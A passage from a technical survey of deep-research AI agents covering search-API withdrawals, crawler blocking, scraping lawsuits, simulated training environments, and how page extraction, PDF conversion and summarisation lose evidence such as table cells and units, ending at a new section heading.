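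Microsoft pointed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, a tool in its agent-building service. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*, it cost between 40% and 483% more than the old APIs. The move was part of a shift from raw search data to products in which a model processes the results first, so developers who switched probably also changed the kind of text their agents received. Large customers such as DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access, so smaller developers were disrupted most.

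A withdrawal can also affect builders who never bought anything from Microsoft. Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, a note for investors, points out that Tavily does not own the search index its product relies on. When a large supplier leaves, Tavily has to replace that source or renegotiate, ideally without its customers noticing. An agent could then repeat a query from the week before at the same address and get results from a different index.

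### Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default

Cloudflare delivers pages for other companies' websites and filters out unwanted traffic. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or a payment arrangement. Site owners could already block these crawlers, but they had to choose to do so. In a blog post the same day, Cloudflare argued that the old arrangement, in which Google copied pages but sent visitors in return, had broken down because AI crawlers sent almost none. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) put Cloudflare's share of the web at about 20% and reported that the company was also testing a "pay per crawl" scheme for publishers.

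Site owners can override Cloudflare's default, which applies to crawlers that collect pages in bulk. Whether it also stops a page reader that opens one page for one user depends on how Cloudflare classifies that program. The default therefore doesn't necessarily cut agents off from a fifth of the web.

If a site blocks the agent's page reader, the agent may get an error message or an empty page. If it blocks the crawler that supplies a search index, the site's pages never appear in the results, and the agent has no way of knowing that they exist.

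### Google and the companies that copy its results

Some search APIs have no index of their own. SerpApi, for example, sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused the company of bypassing security measures and reselling content that Google licenses from others, such as images and real-time data. In its complaint, Google (2025) cited damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation.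 If every search counted as one violation, a million searches would come to at least $200 million, far more than SerpApi's revenue of a few million dollars. SerpApi replied that it only provides access to results that anyone with a web browser can see, and that it does not bypass any login.

So far the court has sided with SerpApi. On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results. Southern (2026), in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, summarised the ruling as saying that getting past a block on public search results is not in itself copyright circumvention. Google filed a narrower complaint about licensed content on 10 August. She dismissed that on 9 November and gave Google until 30 November to try again. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses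 that she ruled only that Google had not alleged enough facts to support its claims, not that the scraping was lawful.

Another federal court reached a different result in a similar case. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results, and the court let most of the DMCA claims go ahead. According to law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit had described specific restrictions in its licence with Google, whereas Google had said little more than that it held licences. The defendants argued that Google's system doesn't control access to the results, because it lets human visitors read them. The court rejected this, comparing the system to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

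The court treated Perplexity, the customer, as a possible violator in its own right because it ran the actual queries. At this stage the court had only to decide whether Reddit's allegations were plausible, so it has not found either company liable. But agent builders who buy scraped results can't assume that the supplier bears all the legal risk.

### Wrong results for automated visitors

While the lawsuits went on, Google also made scraping harder by technical means. The best evidence comes from rank trackers, companies that automatically load Google's results pages to check where their clients' websites appear. Rank trackers and scraping APIs both route their requests through large pools of home internet connections so that they look to Google like requests from ordinary users. US authorities seized one of the largest pools, NetNut, in July 2026, and Google's blocking became much stricter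 from about 11 September. Rijo (2026), in *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*, reports that the rank tracker DemandSphere then found what it calls spurious results on roughly 11% of the pages it collected each day.

Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*, reports that Nozzle, another such company, found altered results on 8% of the results pages it collected. On 58.6% of those pages, the websites it was tracking had disappeared from the top ten. Schwartz (2026), in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, reports that many tracking tools were still not working properly a month after the blocking began.

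Both percentages come from companies that sell this data and depend on collecting it, and neither measured research agents. DemandSphere's chief executive, Ray Grieselhuber, believes Google wants to stop AI labs from using its results pages to answer questions. Whatever Google's motive, a search API that scrapes Google the same way could well receive the same altered pages, and an agent using it would see no error.

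A small share of altered pages could affect many reports. If 8% of results pages were wrong, independently of one another, an agent that ran 20 searches would meet at least one with probability

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81.

The real figure is probably lower, because Google may well alter many pages for one suspicious connection and none for another. Most altered pages might also do no harm, since an agent can search again with different words. DemandSphere responded by starting to publish error and sampling rates alongside its rankings. If search APIs did the same, agents would at least have that information to act on.

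### Testing an agent on a web that changes

These changes in access make test scores harder to interpret. Suppose an agent scores 60% in August and 55% in October, after its builder has switched to a newer model, and the old version scores 52% when rerun in October. The newer model is then 3 points better than the old one, and changes in the web and the search tools account for the old version's 8-point loss. Without the rerun, the newer model would look worse. These numbers are invented, and with a few hundred questions, luck alone could produce differences of this size.

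Such a rerun isn't always possible. Omne, the former GAIA leader, used Bing for search. Most developers who wanted to repeat its result today would have to use Microsoft's replacement or another company's search service, so they would be testing a different system from the one that earned the score. A stable score can also mislead, because a change of supplier could alter many of an agent's answers without changing its average, as in Selvam and Ghosh's comparison.

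Researchers can save every tool output during a test so that others can check what the agent saw. But the saved outputs can't fully replace the web in a later test, because a newer model will send queries that the old one never sent. If the search company's terms forbid storing its results, researchers may not be able to save them at all. A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus avoids these problems, but researchers can't use it to test how well an agent handles blocked pages or a changed search service.

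### Training without the live web

Prices and rate limits affect people who train agents most, because in reinforcement learning an agent attempts each question several times, and a single attempt can take hundreds of searches. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MM-DeepResearch* that search fees easily reach thousands of dollars per training run. *DR Tulu* (2025), the open agent that Hu and colleagues later tested on scientific papers, was trained with search and browsing APIs. Its developers had to write software that stored earlier results and spaced out the calls to stay within the rate limits.

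Its successor avoids the live web during training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released DR Tulu 2 on 1 December 2026. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, describe a method called DR-Anything that builds a simulated search environment in three steps:

1. The builder supplies a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as the names of companies or questions from users.
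2. A deep-research agent explores the collection from each starting point. From what it finds, it writes a training question and a verifier, which is a means of checking answers to that question.
3. The method simulates the queries that an agent would probably send when working on these questions, fetches matching pages from the web once, and adds them to the collection.

From then on, the agent in training searches only this local collection. Chen and colleagues built three environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in them. To measure how much accuracy was lost by training in simulation, they also trained a version on the live web and tested both versions on the live web.

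| Training | Search fees | Waiting for search, per attempt | Accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27.5% |
| On the live web | $4,548 | 186 seconds | 35.4% |
| In simulation | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds | 38.2% |

The fees fell about 260-fold and the wait 233-fold. The remaining $17.52 paid for the searches used to build the environments. Training as a whole improves by less, because the model also needs time and computing power to write its reasoning and queries. If that took another 200 seconds per attempt, for example, the total would fall by roughly half, from 386 seconds to about 201. The larger gain may be that rate limits no longer slow training. On the live web, adding processors eventually stops helping because the search company limits how fast it answers.

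Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no gap between simulation and reality. The 2.8-point lead for simulated training is good evidence that it did no harm here, but is too small to establish that it works better. The finished agent averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open deep-research agent, and came within 0.9 points of a general model nearly a hundred times its size.

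Others have found simulation less reliable. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that search for videos, warns that an agent can learn shortcuts that work only in the simulator. On the live web, the right video may be far down the list, surrounded by misleading ones, or absent. The paper proposes randomly altering the simulated results, differently for each search, so that the agent can't rely on one kind of result list.

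One DR Tulu 2 result fits this concern. Training with a weaker retriever made the agent search more persistently and score higher on the live web than training with a stronger one. An agent that always gets good results has little need to learn to retry, though Chen and colleagues call the result surprising. With the same training questions, a document collection that included the fetched web pages worked better than a fixed one such as Wikipedia. This may partly explain why earlier attempts at local training fell short of training on the live web.

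DR Tulu 2 makes training cheaper and easier to repeat, and its builders have released the environments so that other researchers can train on the same pages. But when the agent answers real questions, it searches the live web like any other. Its user pays for the searches, and the search company can close or change its index. Practice with poor results may make the agent more likely to search again, but searching again can't recover a page that every available search service has left out.

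## What is lost when a web page is turned into text (2025–2026)

When a search service finds the right page, the agent gets an address, and a page reader has to turn whatever is there into text. For years, people who prepared web text for language models gave this step little thought. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of large open training datasets each ran one extraction program on every page, partly because models trained on different programs' output scored about the same. The choice of program matters little for ordinary prose but much more for tables and PDFs, which hold many of the exact figures that people want from a research report.

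### From address to text

The page reader first has to fetch the page, and the server may refuse the request, require a CAPTCHA or take too long to respond. Site owners who block AI programs cause some of these failures. Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, passed 1,430 addresses from live search results to a commercial service that opens each page in a full browser. They got usable clean text from at most 75% of the addresses.

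The reader then either runs the page's scripts or skips them. If it skips them on a site that loads its content with scripts, it gets a nearly empty page and no error message. Running the scripts takes longer, because the browser also loads images, styles and other files. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction*, found that a minority of pages keep their real text inside the script code. Extraction programs typically delete all scripts at the start, so they lose this text.

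Next, the reader strips out menus, advertisements and footers. Most extractors do this with fixed rules. The program jusText, for example, judges each block of a page by its length, its share of links and how many very common words it contains. Paragraphs pass this test easily, but a table of figures has short cells and hardly any words like "the" or "of", so by these rules it resembles a menu. Li and colleagues found that jusText generally removes tables.

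The remaining tables must be converted into lines of text that keep each value next to its label. Merged cells make this difficult. *TESSERA* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a table of governors with the headings "Name", "Term of office" and "Party", where "Term of office" spans two columns for the years each governor took and left office. A program that pairs cells with headings from left to right turns one row into "Name: B. Okafor, Term of office: 2004, Party: 2010". On the Wikipedia pages in the paper's experiments, this method attached a wrong heading, or lost one, in 32.5% of 2.9 million table rows.

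Finally, the page reader cuts the text to a maximum length. Chen and colleagues estimate that the source code of a median web page is about 223,000 tokens long, or about 9,000 without scripts and styles. Even with those removed, fifty pages would take up 450,000 tokens of context. A page reader that keeps only the start of each page loses whatever comes later, such as a results table near the end. The 512-token cut in BrowseComp-Plus removed some of the answers in this way.

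A refused request usually produces an error message, but the later steps tend to fail without one because the program has run exactly as written.

### Empty pages from well-known sites

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Needle in the Web*, saw several of these failures in working agents. They wrote 663 queries based on articles from seven websites. Each query gives three facts from one article, with names replaced by words like "someone", and asks for a page that mentions all three. The researchers tested three commercial systems and three open-source agents, and read the steps the agents took.

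All three open-source agents frequently received an empty response or an error message instead of a page, even from popular sites such as CNN and arXiv. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher fetch pages with ordinary Python libraries that don't run scripts, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such simple methods are not enough for the real web. But the third, CognitiveKernel-Pro, had the same trouble even though it controls a real browser, so running scripts doesn't solve the problem by itself.

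It is hard to tell how much this lowered the scores. DeepResearcher found a correct page for 32.9% of the queries and Search-R1 for 30.8%, about the same as the commercial systems, which scored between 30.2% and 33.2% with their own search tools. CognitiveKernel-Pro scored only 12.4%, but it also tended to check pages for the exact words of the query, which never appear on the right page. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the gaps between systems to scraping errors and incomplete rendering, but do not estimate how much these contributed.

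Search-R1 also lost information by cutting too much from each page. It split the page into pieces and passed on only those containing part of the search snippet. In some cases the right page was in the search results, but the agent failed to return it because it never saw the rest of the page. These queries are an especially hard test for that method because the three facts can come from anywhere in the article. The method would cause fewer failures on questions about a single fact close to the snippet.

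### Good with prose, poor with tables

Trafilatura is a free extractor that many builders use. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) tested it on news articles whose text people had marked by hand. It scored 0.954 on F1, where 1 is perfect and both missing text and text that doesn't belong lower the score. On tables it scored only 0.461, and on five pages of company accounts from StockAnalysis it scored 0.000 because it recovered none of the table contents.

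Liu and Srikanth compared trafilatura with their own method, in which GPT-5.4 writes extraction rules for a site based on a few sample pages. These rules scored 0.929 on tables overall and 0.919 on StockAnalysis. GPT-5.4 also produced the reference tables used for scoring, which may have favoured rules written by the same model. Both researchers work for the company that developed the method. Neither of these concerns would explain a score of zero for trafilatura.

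Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, had people prepare the correct text for 545 pages rich in tables, code and formulas. For tables, they counted the changes needed to turn the extracted table into the correct one and calculated

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (size of the larger table).

For code and formulas they did the same with single characters. A score of 1 again means a perfect copy.

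| Extractor | Tables | Code | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| resiliparse | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

MinerU-HTML is Ma and colleagues' own extractor. A small language model labels each block of the page as main content or not, and the program keeps only the main content. Because the model only labels blocks, it can't invent text, but it can still exclude a block that matters.

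Resiliparse, a fast rule-based extractor, does very badly on tables in this comparison, but it was the best of three extractors in a test by Li and colleagues. They trained models on web pages with tables, changing only the extractor, and then tested the models on questions about tables. The model trained on resiliparse's text got 11.9% right, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. The results probably differ because resiliparse separates cells with plain spaces, which scores badly as table structure but often lets a capable model work out the columns. Trafilatura writes proper Markdown tables but sometimes leaves out what was in the cells, which a model can't recover.

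An agent doesn't train on the pages it reads, so its situation is closer to a test in which a model answers questions from extracted text. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on Wikipedia with two extractors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy was 71.6% with trafilatura and 60.7% with mwparserfromhell, a program made for Wikipedia's own markup. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, the two were less than two points apart. Testing an extractor on one set of questions can therefore miss a large loss of accuracy on another.

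### Following the evidence from page to model

Hua and colleagues traced where the evidence for each answer disappeared. They extracted the text of about seven million English Wikipedia articles with trafilatura and cut it into passages of up to 1,024 tokens. For each question, a search program found candidate passages, a model ranked them, and the top three went to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, which wrote the answer.

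To trace the evidence, they gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original Wikipedia page for each question and had it quote the fragments that supported the known answer. It found valid quotes for 5,883 questions. A program then looked for those quotes in the stored passages, the search results and the three passages the model received.

The extracted text contained the quotes word for word for 59.5% of these questions. This figure somewhat overstates the losses, because extraction often changes spacing or punctuation without harming the content. When Hua and colleagues ignored such differences, the share rose to 72.1%.

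For 449 questions, or 7.6%, at least one quoted fragment was missing from every stored passage, so no search could have found it. In 81% of these cases, the missing fragment was a table cell, a table heading or a caption. Extraction lost 1% of the quoted paragraph fragments, 16% of the table cells, 40% of the figure captions and 44% of the table captions. Of the cells found word for word, 31% were in a passage without the table's first column headings, which could make them hard to interpret.

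One of the questions is who produced the film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*. The answer is in the infobox, the panel of key facts beside a Wikipedia article. The infobox has a single name for the director but a list of two for the producers, and trafilatura dropped the cell that contained the list.

| Infobox row | On Wikipedia | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Directed by | Mel Stuart | Mel Stuart |
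| Screenplay by | Roald Dahl | Roald Dahl |
| Produced by | Stan Margulies, David L. Wolper | (empty) |

The passage with this infobox ranked first, so the search had worked. The model read "Produced by" with nothing after it and answered "Mel Stuart", the director. A reader who checked the source would find Mel Stuart's name in the article's infobox and might easily miss that it belongs to another row.

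### When the evidence is stored but not delivered

Search and ranking caused more loss than extraction. For 16.5% of the 5,883 questions, the stored passages contained the evidence word for word, but search or ranking left it out of the three passages that the model received. Hua and colleagues tested the effect on 715 questions for which one stored passage contained all the quoted evidence but the model had not received that evidence. When they replaced the third passage with the missing one, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%, with 226 answers gained and 16 lost. Inserting a different passage from the same page raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so the gain came from the evidence itself.

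Obvious fixes helped little. Hua and colleagues set trafilatura to keep more of each page. Evidence then survived for twice as many of the 449 questions, but accuracy rose by at most 0.8 points on any set of questions. The recovered text still had to be selected for one of the three places. MinerU-HTML recovered the evidence for 275 of the 449 questions but removed infoboxes as clutter. Giving the model four times as much text raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

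Another option is to skip extraction and show the model screenshots. Wang and colleagues built PixelRAG to do this for all of Wikipedia, and reported that screenshots beat text on six sets of questions. Hua and colleagues reproduced a lead for screenshots of 3.9 to 5.2 points on three sets. When a second model ranked the results for both versions, the difference shrank to between −0.4 and +2.6 points. A screenshot shows a table as a person would see it, but it also has to show the right part of the page.

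### Rebuilding the rows

Hua and colleagues' remedy, Tessera, goes back to the source code of the pages. It uses the ten best passages from the search only to identify which pages to reopen. It then splits those pages into small units, such as a paragraph, a list item or a single table row, and attaches to each the page title, the section headings above it and, for a table row, the column headings. It first copies each merged cell into every position the cell covers, to get the column headings right. A small model picks the units most relevant to the question, and these replace the third passage without making the input longer.

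For the Willy Wonka question, the model now received the line "Produced by: Stan Margulies; David L. Wolper" under the film's title and named both producers. Another question was about Harbhajan Singh's strike rate in the final of a 2015 cricket tournament. The original passages included the other team's batting figures without headings, and the model answered that he hadn't batted. Tessera supplied his row with its headings, showing 6 runs from 3 balls and a strike rate of 200.

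Across 7,851 questions, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.7% with Hua and colleagues' own text search, from 67.7% to 73.9% with PixelRAG's text search, and from 69.6% to 75.2% with PixelRAG's screenshots. On the 390 questions where extraction or cutting had damaged the evidence, it rose from 60.8% to 82.3%. Much of the gain seems to come from titles and headings, since in an earlier version of the experiment, rows and paragraphs added 4.6 points with them and only 1.8 points without them.

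In the first of these comparisons, Tessera gained 620 correct answers but lost 225, some because the passage it replaced had contained the answer. Tessera has been tried only on English Wikipedia, which has plenty of well-made tables. Many other sites use tables only for layout or fill them in with scripts, which would make rows harder to rebuild from the source code.

### PDFs

PDF files often store text by its position on the page, without marking rows or columns, so a converter has to reconstruct tables from the positions. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, tried four converters on the 780-page annual accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, in which nearly 87% of the converted lines are table rows. Docling ran out of memory. Markitdown separated row labels from their figures, so nobody could tell which amount belonged to which item. CloudConvert put up to 30 printed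 rows into one cell. Pymupdf4llm kept the columns aligned.

A simple count of the different numbers recovered would not have shown this, because the three converters that finished each recovered about 15,940.

Even the best converter, pymupdf4llm, changed some values. The accounts list loans at interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent, but it put the decimal points in the cells below the digits, leaving 1100 and 1000. Tamang and colleagues found some kind of damage in only 3.0% of the rows with numbers, and a wrong order of magnitude in 11 rows. But almost all the detached decimal points were in two statements, so a question about either of them is much riskier than average.

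Splitting the converted text into pieces causes a different error, because it can separate a figure from its unit. The accounts give some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), and the unit appears in a heading that is typically 13 lines above the figure and at most 143. When Tamang and colleagues split the text into pieces of about 800 characters, 67.4% of the pieces with figures in table rows had no unit. An agent that guesses the unit can be wrong by a factor of 100. Copying the headings into each piece almost eliminated missing units when the pieces were larger, but at every size they tried, more than a quarter of the pieces still lacked the financial year.

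### What an agent can recover by reopening the page

Most of these measurements come from fixed pipelines, in which a program searches once, picks a few passages and asks a model for an answer. A deep-research agent can search again or open the whole page. We can therefore infer little about such an agent from the jump from 49.1% to 78.5%, because the missing evidence was in the extracted text and the agent could have found it by opening the page. Extraction losses are more likely to affect agents too. If the page reader uses the same extractor, reopening the Willy Wonka article gives the same empty cell.

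Hua and colleagues also tested an agent that could search up to eight times per question but couldn't open pages. With Tessera, its accuracy on FRAMES, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia pages, rose from 59.2% to 64.4%. On MuSiQue, where the facts mostly come from ordinary paragraphs, it rose only from 32.4% to 33.5%. Repeated searching didn't make up for the lost tables, at least for this small model and a single collection of pages. On the open web, an agent might find the producers' names in a film review instead, but it is less likely to find a figure that only one table contains.

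Tamang and colleagues tested rereading more directly on the accounts from Gujarat. They gave an agent tools to search the converted text by keyword and read any range of lines, so it could scroll up to find a unit. It answered 58.8% of 51 questions correctly, compared with 27.5% when its only tool returned passages chosen by an embedding model. However, a single keyword search with no rereading reached 51.0%, and 51 questions are too few to distinguish that from 58.8%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from matching keywords, as in some of the search tests on BrowseComp-Plus.

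An agent can't correct conversion errors by rereading the converted text, which won't show where the decimal point in 1100 belongs. It would have to open the original PDF with another converter, or fetch a web page's source code and read the table there. It needs a reason to do so, which might be an interest rate of 1100% or an empty "Produced by" cell. If the extractor has removed a table completely, the agent sees nothing that would make it suspect an error.

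## What is lost when another model summarises the page (2025–2026)

Even when a page reader extracts a page perfectly, the text is often too long for an agent to keep, so many builders pass it through a summariser first. Unlike an extraction program, a summariser writes new text, so it can add claims that aren't on the page, and its sentences read smoothly no matter what they leave out.

### Length, cost and focus

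An agent's model rereads its whole history at every step. If a page has p tokens and the agent has k steps left, keeping the page adds p × k tokens of reading to the rest of the run. Replacing it with a summary of s tokens adds p + s × k, because the summariser reads the page once and the agent rereads only the summary. For a median page of about 9,000 tokens, with 25 steps left and a 300-token summary, keeping the full page adds 225,000 tokens of reading, while summarising it adds 16,500. The step count and summary length are made up for this example, and model companies usually charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the saving in money is proportionally smaller than the saving in tokens.

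Some agents also can't hold many pages. Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPLANNER*, trained a small deep-research agent with a limit of 32,767 tokens, which is less than the length of four median pages. Builders hope summaries will improve answers too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RECON*, argue that long stretches of irrelevant text weaken a model's reasoning and make it more likely to hallucinate.

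DeepPlanner took its browsing tool from the earlier agent DeepResearcher. The tool works in four steps:

1. The agent sends one or more addresses. The tool receives them together with the user's question and the search query that found them.
2. The tool fetches the first segment of a page. A model summarises whatever is relevant to the query and stores this as notes.
3. From the notes so far, the model decides whether to read the next segment or stop.
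4. The tool returns the notes for each address, and the agent adds them to its history.

The agent receives another model's notes on the page, not the page itself. If the agent opens the registry entry for the acne trial and the first segment gives the planned enrolment, the summarising model might record that number, treat it as sufficient and stop before reaching the actual enrolment of 90. The tool's response pairs each address with its notes and has no separate field for how much of the page the tool read.

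Summaries of this kind are cheap. One training run of about 24,600 attempts at questions cost around $50 in model fees, or about a fifth of a cent per attempt, and most of that went on page summaries. The trained agent answered 67.1% of questions correctly on seven test sets, slightly more than the best earlier agent in the comparison. But Fan and colleagues vary the training method and not the browsing tool, so their experiments don't measure how many wrong answers began with incomplete notes.

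### Omission, distortion and false reports of nothing

A summary can omit the fact that the agent needs, distort it, or falsely report that the page has nothing relevant.

If the summary omits something, the agent may notice the gap and can then reopen the page or look elsewhere. The agent has little reason to check a distorted figure, because nothing appears to be missing. If the summary wrongly indicates that the page has nothing relevant, the agent is prompted to keep searching but also has a reason to rule out the one page that had the answer.

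Xu and colleagues inspected summaries by hand. Their system, RECON, adds a summariser to Search-R1, an agent that searches a copy of Wikipedia in this study. After each search, a small model condenses the top five passages into one summary, and the agent reads only that. They trained this model on about 1.5 million summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, without checking them for invented facts.

One of the researchers reviewed 100 summaries for questions from Natural Questions. Of these, 86 kept what the agent needed and 14 lost some of it, mostly names, dates and numbers. Summaries also distorted some of the text, as when one dropped the "or" from "hit points or health points".

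One question asks who was African footballer of the year in 2014, and the expected answer is Yaya Touré. A retrieved passage named Touré and three others as the only players to win the award more than once. According to the summary, the documents had no specific information about the 2014 winner and mainly covered the award's history. The excerpt printed in the paper doesn't mention 2014 either, so the summary may have been literally correct, but it left out four names the agent could have looked up next.

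The count of 14 is rough. In two other cases that the paper presents as failures, the documents it quotes don't contain the answer. For a question about the next episode of the television series *Scandal*, the retrieved documents were about a Japanese boy band and a South Korean film, so the summariser was right to report nothing relevant. With 100 summaries, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. However, a long web page gives a summariser much more to leave out than five short passages do.

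### Missing numbers in Munin

Losing a detail matters most when the question is about that detail. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. The main test, LitQA2, is a set of multiple-choice questions about findings in biology papers. To save tokens, the first version of Munin summarised each retrieved passage before passing it to the answering model.

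The summaries removed the numbers needed to answer the questions. The model abstained when those numbers were missing, so the fault led to unanswered questions rather than wrong answers, and accuracy was 49.7%. Fischer and colleagues then tried an oracle run, in which the system is given the right text instead of having to find it. With full text in place of summaries, accuracy in this run rose to 82%. When they removed the summaries from the working system, which has to find the papers itself, it reached 86.4%.

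An earlier change to the search supports their diagnosis. A better embedding model raised the share of relevant papers among the top ten results from 44% to 73%, but accuracy increased by only 7.5 points over the same period because the next step was still deleting the figures.

Dropping the summaries may not account for the whole rise from 49.7% to 86.4%, because Fischer and colleagues also redesigned how Munin reads. A separate reader now receives the question and the whole paper, typically 15,000 to 35,000 tokens, in a single call. It must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. Only this short result goes to the main agent, so the agent's context still stays short. However, Munin has to process the full paper each time, and it now returns an answer with a quotation instead of a paraphrase.

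The failures in Munin's summaries were fairly harmless because the model detected that something was missing. A model more prone to guessing could have filled the same gaps from parametric knowledge and given the reader a number with a citation to a paper it had only a summary of.

### A summary written for one question

A summariser needs a goal to decide what is relevant, and it normally gets the agent's current question. But the summary stays in the history after the agent has turned to other questions. If the original question was about the acne trial's enrolment and the agent later needs the trial's sponsor, the summary may well omit the sponsor's name, even though it answered the original question well.

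Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, measured this effect. Compaction means shortening what is already in the context. The researchers took 300 short paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading test in which several questions share one text. They gave each method one question while it shortened the paragraph and withheld the others until afterwards. They compared each method with deleting sentences at random until the same amount of text remained.

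In one of their examples, a seven-sentence paragraph describes the life of the poet Pushkin. The known question asks whether he was a published author recognised by the literary world, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna kept the two sentences that answer it when it shortened the paragraph. A hidden question asks what was happening to him in 1820. The model had deleted the sentence with the answer, which is that the government was transferring him away from the capital. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 with the full paragraph and 0.00 with the shortened one.

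Yao and colleagues chose this paragraph as an illustration, but the averages show the same pattern. When GPT-6 Luna kept about a quarter of the text, choosing sentences for the known question raised its accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over random deletion. On the hidden questions, the difference was −0.4 points (interval −1.5 to +0.6). Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the known one, and fell by 2.9 points on questions that relied on other sentences.

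They also had two models write summaries of the same length. Summaries written for the known question gave accuracies of 88.5% and 89.2% on it, about as high as with the full text. The table gives their accuracy on the hidden questions, in percentage points above or below random deletion.

| Model that wrote the summary | Written for the known question | Written for unknown later questions |
|---|---|---|
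| Qwen3.8-Flash | −2.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.9 | +10.9 |

The 0.9 is too small to distinguish from zero, so a summary aimed at one question was no better for the other questions than deleting sentences blindly, and with the weaker result it was worse. A general summary did much better on those. Page summarisers in research agents usually write summaries aimed at one question.

An agent can reopen the page if it can tell that it needs to. Yao and colleagues asked the model whether the shortened text was enough to answer each hidden question, and let it reread the full text for the quarter of questions where it was least confident. Overall accuracy on the hidden questions rose from 67% to 74%, still far below the 89% it reached when it had the full text for every question. Rereading for a random quarter produced most of that gain, so the model was not very good at recognising when a sentence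 it needed was missing.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of task. Yao and colleagues also used recordings of a customer-service agent, whose later steps require exact order numbers and product numbers. On these recordings, selecting text for the current step beat random deletion on later steps by 22.3 points. Selection kept the number that a later step needed in 66.4% of cases, and random deletion did so in 42.4%. Research that keeps returning to the same few facts might work like this too. A survey that needs something different from a page on each visit is probably closer to the MultiRC questions, although those paragraphs had at most 20 sentences and no live agent took part.

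Summaries written with later steps in mind can be less useful for the current step. On a smaller set of the customer-service recordings, a method that tried to anticipate later steps gained 12.8 points on those steps but lost 10.6 points on the current step.

### Where summaries help

RECON improved its agent despite the losses Xu and colleagues found. The average context shrank from 948 tokens to 620, and the time per question fell from 28.8 seconds to 19.9. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 30.3% to 34.7% for an agent with 3 billion parameters and from 43.1% to 44.4% for one with 7 billion.

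These gains in accuracy don't all come from summarising. Because summaries are short, Xu and colleagues let RECON retrieve five passages per search and search up to five times, while plain Search-R1 was limited to three passages and three searches. A builder may well want to use the saved space this way, but the comparison doesn't show whether Search-R1 would have done as well with the higher limits. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, both sizes of agent did slightly worse with summaries.

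The agent's performance depended heavily on the quality of the summariser. Xu and colleagues trained theirs first to recognise relevant passages and then to write summaries. When they skipped the first stage, the larger agent's training broke down and it scored 30.4%, below the 43.1% that Search-R1 scored without summaries.

RECON's agent can search again when a summary is empty, and Xu and colleagues think this makes up for many of the losses. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, so another search has a fair chance of finding it. A measurement in a biology paper may appear nowhere else, which probably explains some of the difference between RECON's results and Munin's.

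Summaries can work better than full documents for some tasks. *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that advises on research ideas by comparing them with earlier papers. A cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarised each section of 24,146 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, which made each paper about 16 times shorter. The system then rated 1,000 later submissions, and Liu and colleagues calculated what share of its top-rated 30% the conference had accepted. The conference had accepted 31.9% of all 1,000.

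| Earlier papers supplied as | GPT-4o-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 45.0% | 44.3% | 46.7% |
| Abstracts only | 47.0% | 45.7% | 49.0% |
| Abstracts and section summaries | 47.7% | 48.3% | 50.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the number of papers that fit into the context. The differences are small (3.6 points for DeepSeek-R1 is about 11 of 300 papers), but all three models improved. A good part of the gain comes from abstracts, which the papers' own authors wrote. The task also suits summaries, because a model judging whether an idea is new needs to know roughly what many papers did, and one missing figure hardly matters.

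### Letting the agent write its own summaries

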